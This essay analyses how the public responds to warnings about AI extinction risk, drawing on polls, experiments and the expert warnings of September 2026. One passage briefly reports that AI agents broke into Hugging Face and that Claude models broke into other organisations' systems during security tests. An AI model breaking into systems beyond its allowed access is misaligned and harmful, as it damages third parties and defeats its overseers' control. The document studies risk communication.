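AI experts agree more on other questions. Field found that 77% agree that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% think safety work slows progress and wastes time. A campaign could truthfully report either figure, with a warning about the small sample, but a majority of 77% might not impress people. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* describes an experiment in which people who read that 97% of climate scientists agreed raised their estimate of the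 agreement from 79% to 92%, while those who read that only 63% agreed lowered theirs from 79% to 67%. By the same logic, someone who had assumed that nearly all AI experts were concerned would become less sure after hearing 77%.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four polls that AI Impacts ran in 2024, with about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven arguments and then gave a new estimate. The argument from expert opinion, which cited experts who gave extinction a substantial probability such as 5%, was the worst of the eleven at raising estimates and did worse than a control argument that AI might contribute to music production.

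A commenter on the post suggested that the experts' figure of 5% lowered people's estimates. Before reading anything, participants had given a median of 11% and an average of 24%, so 5% may have sounded reassuring. If so, people did move towards the experts, who were less worried than the participants had been. The evidence is thin, because only about 45 of the 500 participants saw each of the eleven arguments, and AI Impacts itself calls the poll small and scrappy.

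In the same polls, people's responses depended on whether they heard the other side. In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. In the main round, which had no counterarguments, 20% of participants raised their estimates and 15% lowered them. An honest account of expert opinion on AI has to include both sides, so the first round is closer to what would happen in practice.

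Studies on other subjects also suggest that visible disagreement weakens a message. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* covered 48 experiments and found that most of the harmful effects, such as lower belief, came from showing scientists in conflict. Guo, Liu and Chen (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication*, found that disagreement had a small negative effect on attitudes (*d* = −0.12), about the same size as the gain from a consensus message. Disagreement didn't make the communicators seem less credible. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, combined 28 studies and found that admitting uncertainty had no overall effect on trust.

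Experts agree on climate change, so the public is worse off when it becomes less certain. Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025), in *The gateway (mis)belief model*, found that misinformation sets off the gateway steps in reverse, lowering perceived agreement and, through it, support for action. On AI, a person who becomes less certain after hearing conflicting experts may simply have learned that the experts disagree.

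Warnings can still affect opinion without any claim about consensus. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read five headlines about AI as an existential threat rated AI's ability to cause catastrophe about a quarter of a point higher on a five-point scale than people who read no headlines. They still considered immediate harms such as misinformation and job losses more likely than catastrophe, and the headlines didn't consistently make them less worried about those harms.

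Longer exposure seems to change opinions more, at least among newcomers to the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on 89 people who attended a Harvard discussion of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in March 2026. After the event, which included a two-sided conversation, their median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. Among people who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them. The audience had chosen to come and answered the second survey as part of the event, so it is unclear how long the change lasted or whether a less interested audience would respond the same way.

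### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes Coxon's post on X, which accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI had not fully grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff had, but believed they must reach superintelligence first because nobody else would act responsibly. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) adds that Coxon called for more coordination between companies and suggested that preventing a race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

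The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that the estimate was Hubinger's own, not an official company figure.

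On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", arguing that companies should control how fast their models gain new abilities. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all publicly endorsed the idea, according to SmarterArticles' blog post *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The day before the essay was published, President Trump had said that he had no concerns about extinction and worried more about America losing the AI race. Soon afterwards he was calling such fears a hoax.

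These statements resembled consensus messages, since Coxon wrote about what "the people building AI" believe and Hubinger wrote "we", but neither said how many colleagues agreed. AI Impacts' 2024 survey can't show how many did, because most of its respondents estimated the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment without a deadline, whereas Hubinger estimated the chance that everyone dies within ten years.

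### What moved

Most of the September polls asked new questions, so they show what people thought after the warnings but not whether the warnings changed it. That takes a question that pollsters had asked before in the same words:

| Question | Before the warnings | After the warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI having a negative impact on society? (Reuters and Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, 17–20 September |
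| Will AI do more harm than good in your daily life? (Quinnipiac) | About the same, March 2026 | 53%, 24–27 September |
| Is AI somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity? (Yahoo and YouGov) | 53%, October 2025 | No later poll known |

The Straits Times reported that the Reuters figure was the highest since the pollster began asking in March. But the three-point rise from August to September could be chance. The September poll had a margin of error of three points, and if the August poll had the same margin, the margin for the change is about four points. Quinnipiac University called its figure "little changed", even though its second poll came after the summer's incidents and the warnings.

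Neither question is about extinction, so someone could come to fear for humanity's survival in ten years' time and still give the same answer about AI in daily life. The Yahoo and YouGov question is about extinction, but a single poll can't show whether opinion has changed.

SmarterArticles compares that 53% with the 63% in Politico's September poll who saw at least a moderate risk, and concludes that belief "rose on cue". But people can call a risk moderate without thinking the outcome likely, so Politico's question would get a higher figure even if nobody had changed their mind.

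The blog post also argues that behaviour didn't change, but its main evidence predates the warnings. It cites, for example, a London march on 28 February that drew around 300 people, which organisers called the largest protest ever held specifically about AI safety, and a March Gallup survey whose list of 16 national worries did not include AI.

Even a real effect would have been hard to detect in these polls. If the warnings changed opinions as much as the climate messages changed personal beliefs, a share of 50% would rise to between 52% and 54%. Distinguishing a three-point rise from chance would require at least 2,000 people in each poll, but the September Reuters poll had 1,277.

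An earlier case also suggests that expert warnings have a limited effect on worry, even when people agree with them. After the one-sentence statement on extinction risk in May 2023, 59% of American adults agreed with it when pollsters showed it to them, according to *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*. But an estimated 68% worried about AI in daily life only a little or not at all, compared with 71% in April.

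### Warnings or incidents?

Even if the three-point rise in the Reuters poll was real, the warnings would be only one of several possible causes. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Days later, Anthropic reported that three versions of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests, after a configuration error gave them internet access. In August, OpenAI said it could no longer rule out that its next model would reach the "Critical" level of its own scale for dangerous abilities. On 3 September, members of Congress announced a bill to ban superintelligence. People polled in mid-September could have heard about all of these events.

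Polls asking the same question on 7 and 10 September could have separated the effect of Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings from the direct effect of the July incidents. They could not have shown how much the incidents changed people's response to those warnings. A warning that AI could escape control probably sounds more plausible two months after some AI agents did. The incidents may also have prompted some of the warnings, in which case it makes little sense to ask how much each would have done alone.

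An experiment could separate them by showing Hubinger's estimate to a random half of participants and asking everyone the same questions. Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments are close to this design, but they took place in 2024, before the break-ins, and did not feature a named insider.

### Who is giving the warning

Climate messages cite scientists, while the best-known warnings about AI come from people who build it. In a Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and most of that group said they had none. This distrust may weaken a warning from Amodei, but the question didn't cover researchers such as Hubinger or people who have quit AI companies.

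In the resignation thread, Coxon responded to the common suspicion that such warnings are marketing by writing "This is not a marketing stunt". Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence* quotes Coxon's further claim that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press but express fear in private. If so, the public hears less alarm than the companies' staff feel.

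Coxon's account is fairly good evidence that the fear is sincere, because someone who resigns and accuses two employers of recklessness is unlikely to be promoting either. The private conversations are harder to assess, because outsiders can't check them and Coxon may have talked mostly to colleagues with similar worries. Anthropic's reputation for taking safety seriously also helped draw Coxon there, so its staff probably worry more than AI researchers in general.

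Sincerity doesn't make the estimate accurate, either. Hubinger may honestly believe the risk is above 10%, yet his odds of extinction could be a hundred times too high or too low. A member of the public who decides that the warnings are genuine has learned what some insiders think, which is the first step of the gateway model, but still has to decide how much to trust their opinion.

Political identity has so far had little effect on how much Americans fear AI, but that could change. If Trump's supporters follow him in calling the fear a hoax, Kahan's theory predicts that further warnings would push them and other Americans apart. The climate experiments give some reason to doubt this prediction, since consensus messages rarely backfired even on a subject that had divided Americans for decades.

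## How should an uncertain catastrophe be described?

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger warned of a risk above 10% within the next decade. The one-sentence statement of 2023 gave no probability or time period. Someone who read only the first could form a very different idea of the danger from someone who read only the second, even if the people behind both texts agreed about it.

Researchers have tested many such choices on readers, mostly with climate reports, economic statistics and health campaigns, and more recently with warnings about AI. Some tests measure whether people understood the message, and others whether it moved them. A warning can do well on one and badly on the other, which is a problem when nobody knows how worried people ought to be.

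### Words or numbers

The IPCC uses "very likely" to mean a probability of at least 90%, but readers take it to mean a good deal less. In a study with samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages, people read sentences from IPCC reports, including one stating that heatwaves and heavy rain would very likely become more frequent. Fordham University reports that most took this to mean a probability of around 70%, and that Budescu and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among Americans.

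Readers tend to interpret verbal descriptions of probability as closer to 50% than intended. Climate reports contain many findings with high probabilities, so readers underestimate them. With AI, readers would probably overestimate the risk, because most published estimates are low. If a panel called a 3% risk "extremely unlikely", many readers might think it was several times higher. Others might think it was lower, since people interpret these words very differently. Some take "unlikely" to mean a 5% chance and others a 50% chance.

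Putting the numerical range beside the phrase brought participants' interpretations closer to what the IPCC intended and helped them distinguish between terms. The share of correct interpretations doubled for the most extreme terms, where the gain was largest and which AI estimates would mostly need. But only a small minority had interpreted "very likely" correctly to begin with, so most participants may still have misread it when they saw the range.

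Word choice also matters when the numerical meaning is the same. "Unlikely" and "a small probability" can both describe a 5% chance, but "unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening, and "a small probability" to the possibility that it will. The IPCC recommends negative terms such as "unlikely" for low probabilities. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025), in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, argue that this is a mistake. In their research with more than 4,000 people in Britain, some of the IPCC's wording made scientists seem "divided" and their predictions "extreme or implausible", according to the news report *How the UN's language around climate change risks is 'eroding' public trust* (2025).

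Scientists are divided on the risk from AI. Some readers may infer this from the word "unlikely", but the word doesn't mean that, so it is better to tell them directly. A campaigner who writes "a real chance" and a company spokesman who writes "very unlikely" may also both be honestly describing a risk of 5%. Including the figure would at least show readers that the two agree on the probability.

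### Admitting how little is known

Scientists and journalists often worry that people will trust them less if they admit to uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, using four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, one group read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third read the estimate and a sentence saying there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

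The table pools all four experiments. The numbers are values of Cohen's *d*, compared with people who read the bare estimate.

| What readers saw beside the estimate | How uncertain the figure seemed | Trust in the figure | Trust in its source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | +0.43 | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A sentence saying it was uncertain | +0.88 | −0.55 | −0.21 |

If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of −0.55 means that about 71% of the people who read the vague sentence trusted the figure less than the average reader of the bare estimate did. For the range, it was about 56%. The range also barely affected trust in the source. This held for migration figures, a divisive subject in Britain, and people's opinions about immigration didn't change how they reacted to the uncertainty.

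In the third experiment, giving a range with no central estimate reduced trust in the figure, while giving the same range with a central estimate had no significant effect. Adding only the word "estimated" did not reduce trust, but it also did not convey to readers that the figure was uncertain.

The team then tested the range on readers of the BBC News website. In October 2019, 1,531 people answered questions about an article on unemployment after being shown one of three versions at random. Those who read that the rate had risen to "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" noticed the uncertainty, and they trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as the other readers did. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger study of COVID-19 statistics, with 10,519 people, in which showing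 uncertainty slightly lowered trust in the number but did not change trust in the source.

All of these numbers describe the present. Somebody could in principle count the unemployed, and the range shows how far the count might be off. When half of AI researchers' answers lie between 1% and 25%, the range shows how far the researchers disagree. This is closer to the open conflict between scientists that has slightly weakened messages in other experiments, so giving a range may do more harm for AI than the small effect in the table suggests.

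In the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved and doubled the width of the range, and readers thought the figure about equally uncertain each time. They seem to notice that there is a range more than how wide it is. Readers could therefore mistake "between 1% and 25%" for an ordinary margin of error unless the writer adds that the higher answer is 25 times the lower one.

### Fear

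Health campaigners have argued for decades about whether frightening people works. The largest review covered 127 articles on experiments from 1962 to 2014, with 248 separate samples and more than 27,000 people. Each experiment compared a frightening message with a milder one or none. On average, the frightening message shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, so about 61% of the people who received it scored above the comparison group's average.

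Dolores Albarracín, who co-wrote the review, said there were "no identifiable circumstances" in which fear-based appeals backfire (University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015)). The appeals worked better when they presented the danger as severe and the audience as susceptible to it, and when they told people about an effective action they could take. Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015) reports that Albarracín still advised against relying on fear alone and thought that training people in the skills they need would do more in most cases.

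Researchers disagree about how much it matters to offer people something they can do. University of Waterloo's *Fear Appeals in Health Communication Campaigns* contrasts this review with a 2013 analysis of only six studies, in which threat had an effect only when people felt able to act, and feeling able to act had an effect only when the threat was high. The 2013 analysis implies that fear without a remedy has no effect, while the larger review found that it has some effect, but less than fear with a remedy.

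This is a problem for warnings about AI. A smoker can stop smoking, but the truck driver Ron Theusch was probably right that he couldn't do anything to control AI. The nearest thing to a remedy is political action, such as supporting a law, and its benefit depends on what many other people do. None of the 248 samples can show whether fear works the same way when the remedy is so remote.

Johanna, a master's student at the University of Oxford, tested this question on AI by randomly dividing 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different article on how AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article focused on the danger, one on promising efforts to prevent it, and one moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was a control.

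The frightening article raised people's sense of the risk most. Among its readers, 9% rated the existential risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. It also produced the most support for a six-month pause in AI development. But all three articles raised support for a federal AI regulator by similar amounts. The hopeful article raised it most, though the difference could be due to chance. Readers of the hopeful article found it more credible and were more convinced that regulation would work, which fits the finding that people respond to a remedy.

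Johanna urges caution because she tested many outcomes without firm hypotheses. A commenter also pointed out that the study used one article for each emotion, so something other than the emotion could have caused the differences.

Even a perfect version of this experiment would show only what persuades people, not whether their concern is justified. A frightening article about a danger with a true probability of one in a million might raise concern just as much.

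### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics object even to sincere extinction warnings. In 2023, *Nature*'s editors urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line quoted in *Big bang, low bar*. These critics argue that dramatic talk of extinction takes up a large share of limited attention, money and officials' time, leaving less for harms that are already happening, such as biased decisions, deepfake pornography and misinformation. They often add that this suits the technology companies, which would prefer rules about hypothetical future systems to rules about their present products.

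*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates the steps in the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms by creating hype and investment in AI. The argument requires that the hype exists, that talk of extinction causes it, and that it draws attention away from present harms. The second step is doubtful because the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. The release could have caused the investment, which could then have caused the fears.

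Hoes and Gilardi tested a narrower claim, that hearing about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content. Each participant saw five headlines about existential threats, five about immediate harms, five about AI's benefits, or none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In later versions, they also rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

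While the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity for catastrophe, their effect on ratings of immediate harms was small and inconsistent:

| Effect of existential headlines on ratings of immediate harms | May 2024 (3,000 people) | June 2024 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, on a 10-point scale | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact, on a 10-point scale | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The fall of 0.42 is the study's best evidence for distraction. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it disappeared in the larger experiment a few weeks later. The results are good evidence that five headlines don't make a reader stop caring about deepfakes.

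The experiments are much weaker evidence about the original complaint. Participants could rate every danger at 9 out of 10, but newspapers have limited front-page space and parliaments have limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise, and to regulators' attention. A study of those effects would have to count things like hearings, grants and staff before and after extinction became a political subject, and allow for the possibility that the subject brought in new money and time.

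### Which warnings about AI move people?

Critics of AI coverage often object to writers who describe a program as if it had thoughts and wishes. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) edited articles into two versions, with and without such language. Where one version read that nobody understood how language models "think and make the decisions they do", the other read that nobody understood "the mechanisms behind them". The 718 Americans in the study changed their opinions by about the same amount whichever version they read, on questions from job losses to human control.

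A further 97 people read three unedited articles about severe dangers from AI, and they did think worse of AI's impact on society afterwards. They also had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence is very strong for the change in views on impact, but weaker for testing because the questions about it were not the same before and after. It was unclear whether the articles changed readers' views on the more specific danger of people losing control of AI.

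Warnings about extinction also do badly when people compare them with other warnings. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four short messages, drawn from 18, and asked which would make them most and least likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Of the six themes the messages covered, jobs and children ranked highest and existential risk ranked last overall. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it ranked fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

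The method compares messages only with one another, without a control group, so even the lowest-ranked theme could move people more than no message would. Each theme also had only three messages, so one bad sentence could sharply lower its average, as happened to mental health because of a line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality. Participants reported what they thought would make them act, which may differ from what would. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public, so they were looking for the most effective message, not the most accurate one.

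They explain the result partly by the fear of death. They argue that people defend themselves against reminders that they will die, so a slogan like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" catches their attention and then makes them look away. This is hard to reconcile with Albarracín's finding that frightening messages don't backfire. Their other explanation seems stronger to me. They say that people engage with dangers they can relate to their own lives, and a takeover by superintelligent machines resembles nothing people have experienced.

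An October 2026 experiment on two other subjects supports this. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that asks people about their circumstances and then helps them write a story in which a distant policy problem affects their own lives. One group wrote for about six minutes about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. Another wrote about a cyberattack on satellites. Both groups felt closer to the problem than people who read an expert's story on the same subject, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations.

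Feeling closer to an event didn't always change what people wanted done. Compared with the expert's story, support for action rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but by only 0.16 for science funding. Nobody in these experiments wrote about AI. If the technique works for AI, it would be a good way to make people feel a danger but not to tell them how probable it is, because a story about your own street feels equally close whether the event has a 10% chance or a one-in-a-million chance of happening.

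The political research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal Americans in July and August 2026, in which participants used dials to register their reactions as they listened. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, followed by the Hugging Face break-in, and only then future catastrophe. The order is plausible, since each step makes the next less strange. But the dials measure how much people like what they are hearing, and showing that this order changes more minds than another would take a randomised experiment.

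### An audience at Harvard

The most direct test of a full argument for extinction risk is the March 2026 event at Harvard, where the median estimate among 89 people rose from 50% to 70%. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book under discussion, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then raised counterarguments in a 35-minute moderated conversation, which was followed by 13 minutes of questions. The surveys came before and after the whole event, so they can't isolate the effect of the talk.

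Participants chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%, and the median moved up by one range. That makes the change look bigger than it was. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times. How much people moved depended on how much they had already heard:

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
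| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The obvious explanation is that newcomers heard something new. Ashkinaze and colleagues' stories also had larger effects on people who knew less about the subject. But the newcomers' 60% is only nine people, and the experts' 20% is only two.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists further limits. About 180 people chose to attend an event about a book with an alarming title, and only half completed both surveys. Some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even though answers were anonymous. Respondents had to assume that AI development would go largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates. Soares is also one of the study's two authors.

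Above all, there was no control group. A fair comparison would have randomly assigned half the audience to an equally good lecture by a sceptic. If those people had lowered their estimates by as much as the others raised theirs, we would have learned that an hour with a confident speaker moves newcomers, whatever the speaker's opinion, but little about the strength of the case for extinction risk.

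### Who speaks, and for how long it lasts

Campaigners increasingly pay other people to deliver their message. ControlAI, a group that warns about existential risk, got just over 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026, while one video it paid another creator to make got 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An episode of the popular science show SciShow that it sponsored got 1.8 million. View counts measure how many people a messenger reaches. Researchers would have to give random groups the same script from a familiar presenter, a company insider or an academic to learn whether the familiar presenter is also more convincing.

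An even bigger gap in the evidence is how long these effects last. The Harvard audience, the headline readers, Johanna's participants and the people who read alarming articles all answered their questions straight afterwards. Hou and colleagues point out that repeated exposure over months might do more than a single sitting. It might equally do less, as with the climate message that had no detectable effect on Americans' beliefs six months later. Until someone runs a follow-up survey after a month, which would be cheap, it is safest to treat all these effects as first reactions.

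### How astronomers reworded their warnings

Astronomers have a lot of practice at announcing small chances of enormous disasters. In 1999 they adopted the Torino scale, which rates an asteroid from 0 to 10 according to its chance of hitting Earth and the energy it would release. Levels 2 to 4 were originally labeled "events meriting concern". In December 2004 an asteroid later named Apophis reached level 4, the highest rating so far, with a 2.7% chance of a collision in 2029. Within days, astronomers used older images of the asteroid to rule out that collision.

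In a typical asteroid alarm, the estimated chance of a hit rises before it drops to zero. Suppose early observations show only that an asteroid will cross a strip of space 100 times as wide as Earth, and that Earth lies inside the strip. The chance of a hit is about 1%. If better observations narrow the strip to 33 Earth-widths and Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to 3%. When the strip narrows again, Earth usually falls outside it and the chance drops to zero. A reader who doesn't know that this rise is normal will think the danger keeps getting worse.

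In 2005 astronomers changed the label for levels 2 to 4 of the Torino scale, which rates asteroid hazards, to "meriting attention by astronomers". The descriptions of those levels now say that new observations will most likely return the object to level 0. When asteroid 2024 YR4 reached level 3 in early 2025, its chance of hitting Earth rose to about 3% and then fell almost to nothing within a week, as the description had said was likely. The asteroid still made headlines, and nobody tested whether the new wording kept people calmer. But anyone who looked up the scale could learn who needed to act and that the rating would probably fall.

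Writers about AI can borrow the first half of this, because more than three-quarters of the experts in Field's survey agreed to something close to "merits attention by researchers." The second half doesn't apply, because AI risk has no strip that narrows as the evidence comes in. After years of new evidence, researchers' estimates are still spread over most of the scale, and nobody can promise that the next observation will settle the matter.

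### One headline, rewritten

Newspapers have reported the 2023 AI Impacts survey with lines such as "Experts say 5% chance of extinction", which is misleading in several ways. The experts were people who publish AI research, most of whom hadn't thought about the question at length. The 5% was their median answer, not a figure they agreed on. The question covered permanent and severe disempowerment as well as extinction, and had no deadline.

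The published figures allow something better. Since the median was 5%, at least half of the researchers answered 5% or less, and 47% answered 10% or more. A headline and the line beneath it could read:

> **AI researchers split on chance that AI wipes out or permanently disempowers humanity: half say 5% or less, 47% say 10% or more**
>
> *In 2023, 1,321 researchers with recent papers at leading AI venues estimated the risk, with no deadline. The middle answer was 5% and the average 16%. About 15% of those invited to the survey took part.*

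This version gives a central figure and the spread, the format that reduced trust in the source least in van der Bles and colleagues' research. It avoids probability words that readers could interpret differently. But it is four times as long as the original, and an editor with room for only seven words would do better to drop the number and write "AI researchers disagree widely about extinction risk". For the 2024 survey, the line beneath should give a middle answer of 10%, with half of the answers between 1% and 25%.

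An editor could test the longer headline by showing it to a random half of a group of readers and the original to the rest. The editor would then ask everyone what share of the researchers put the chance at 10% or more, which readers of the original would have to guess.
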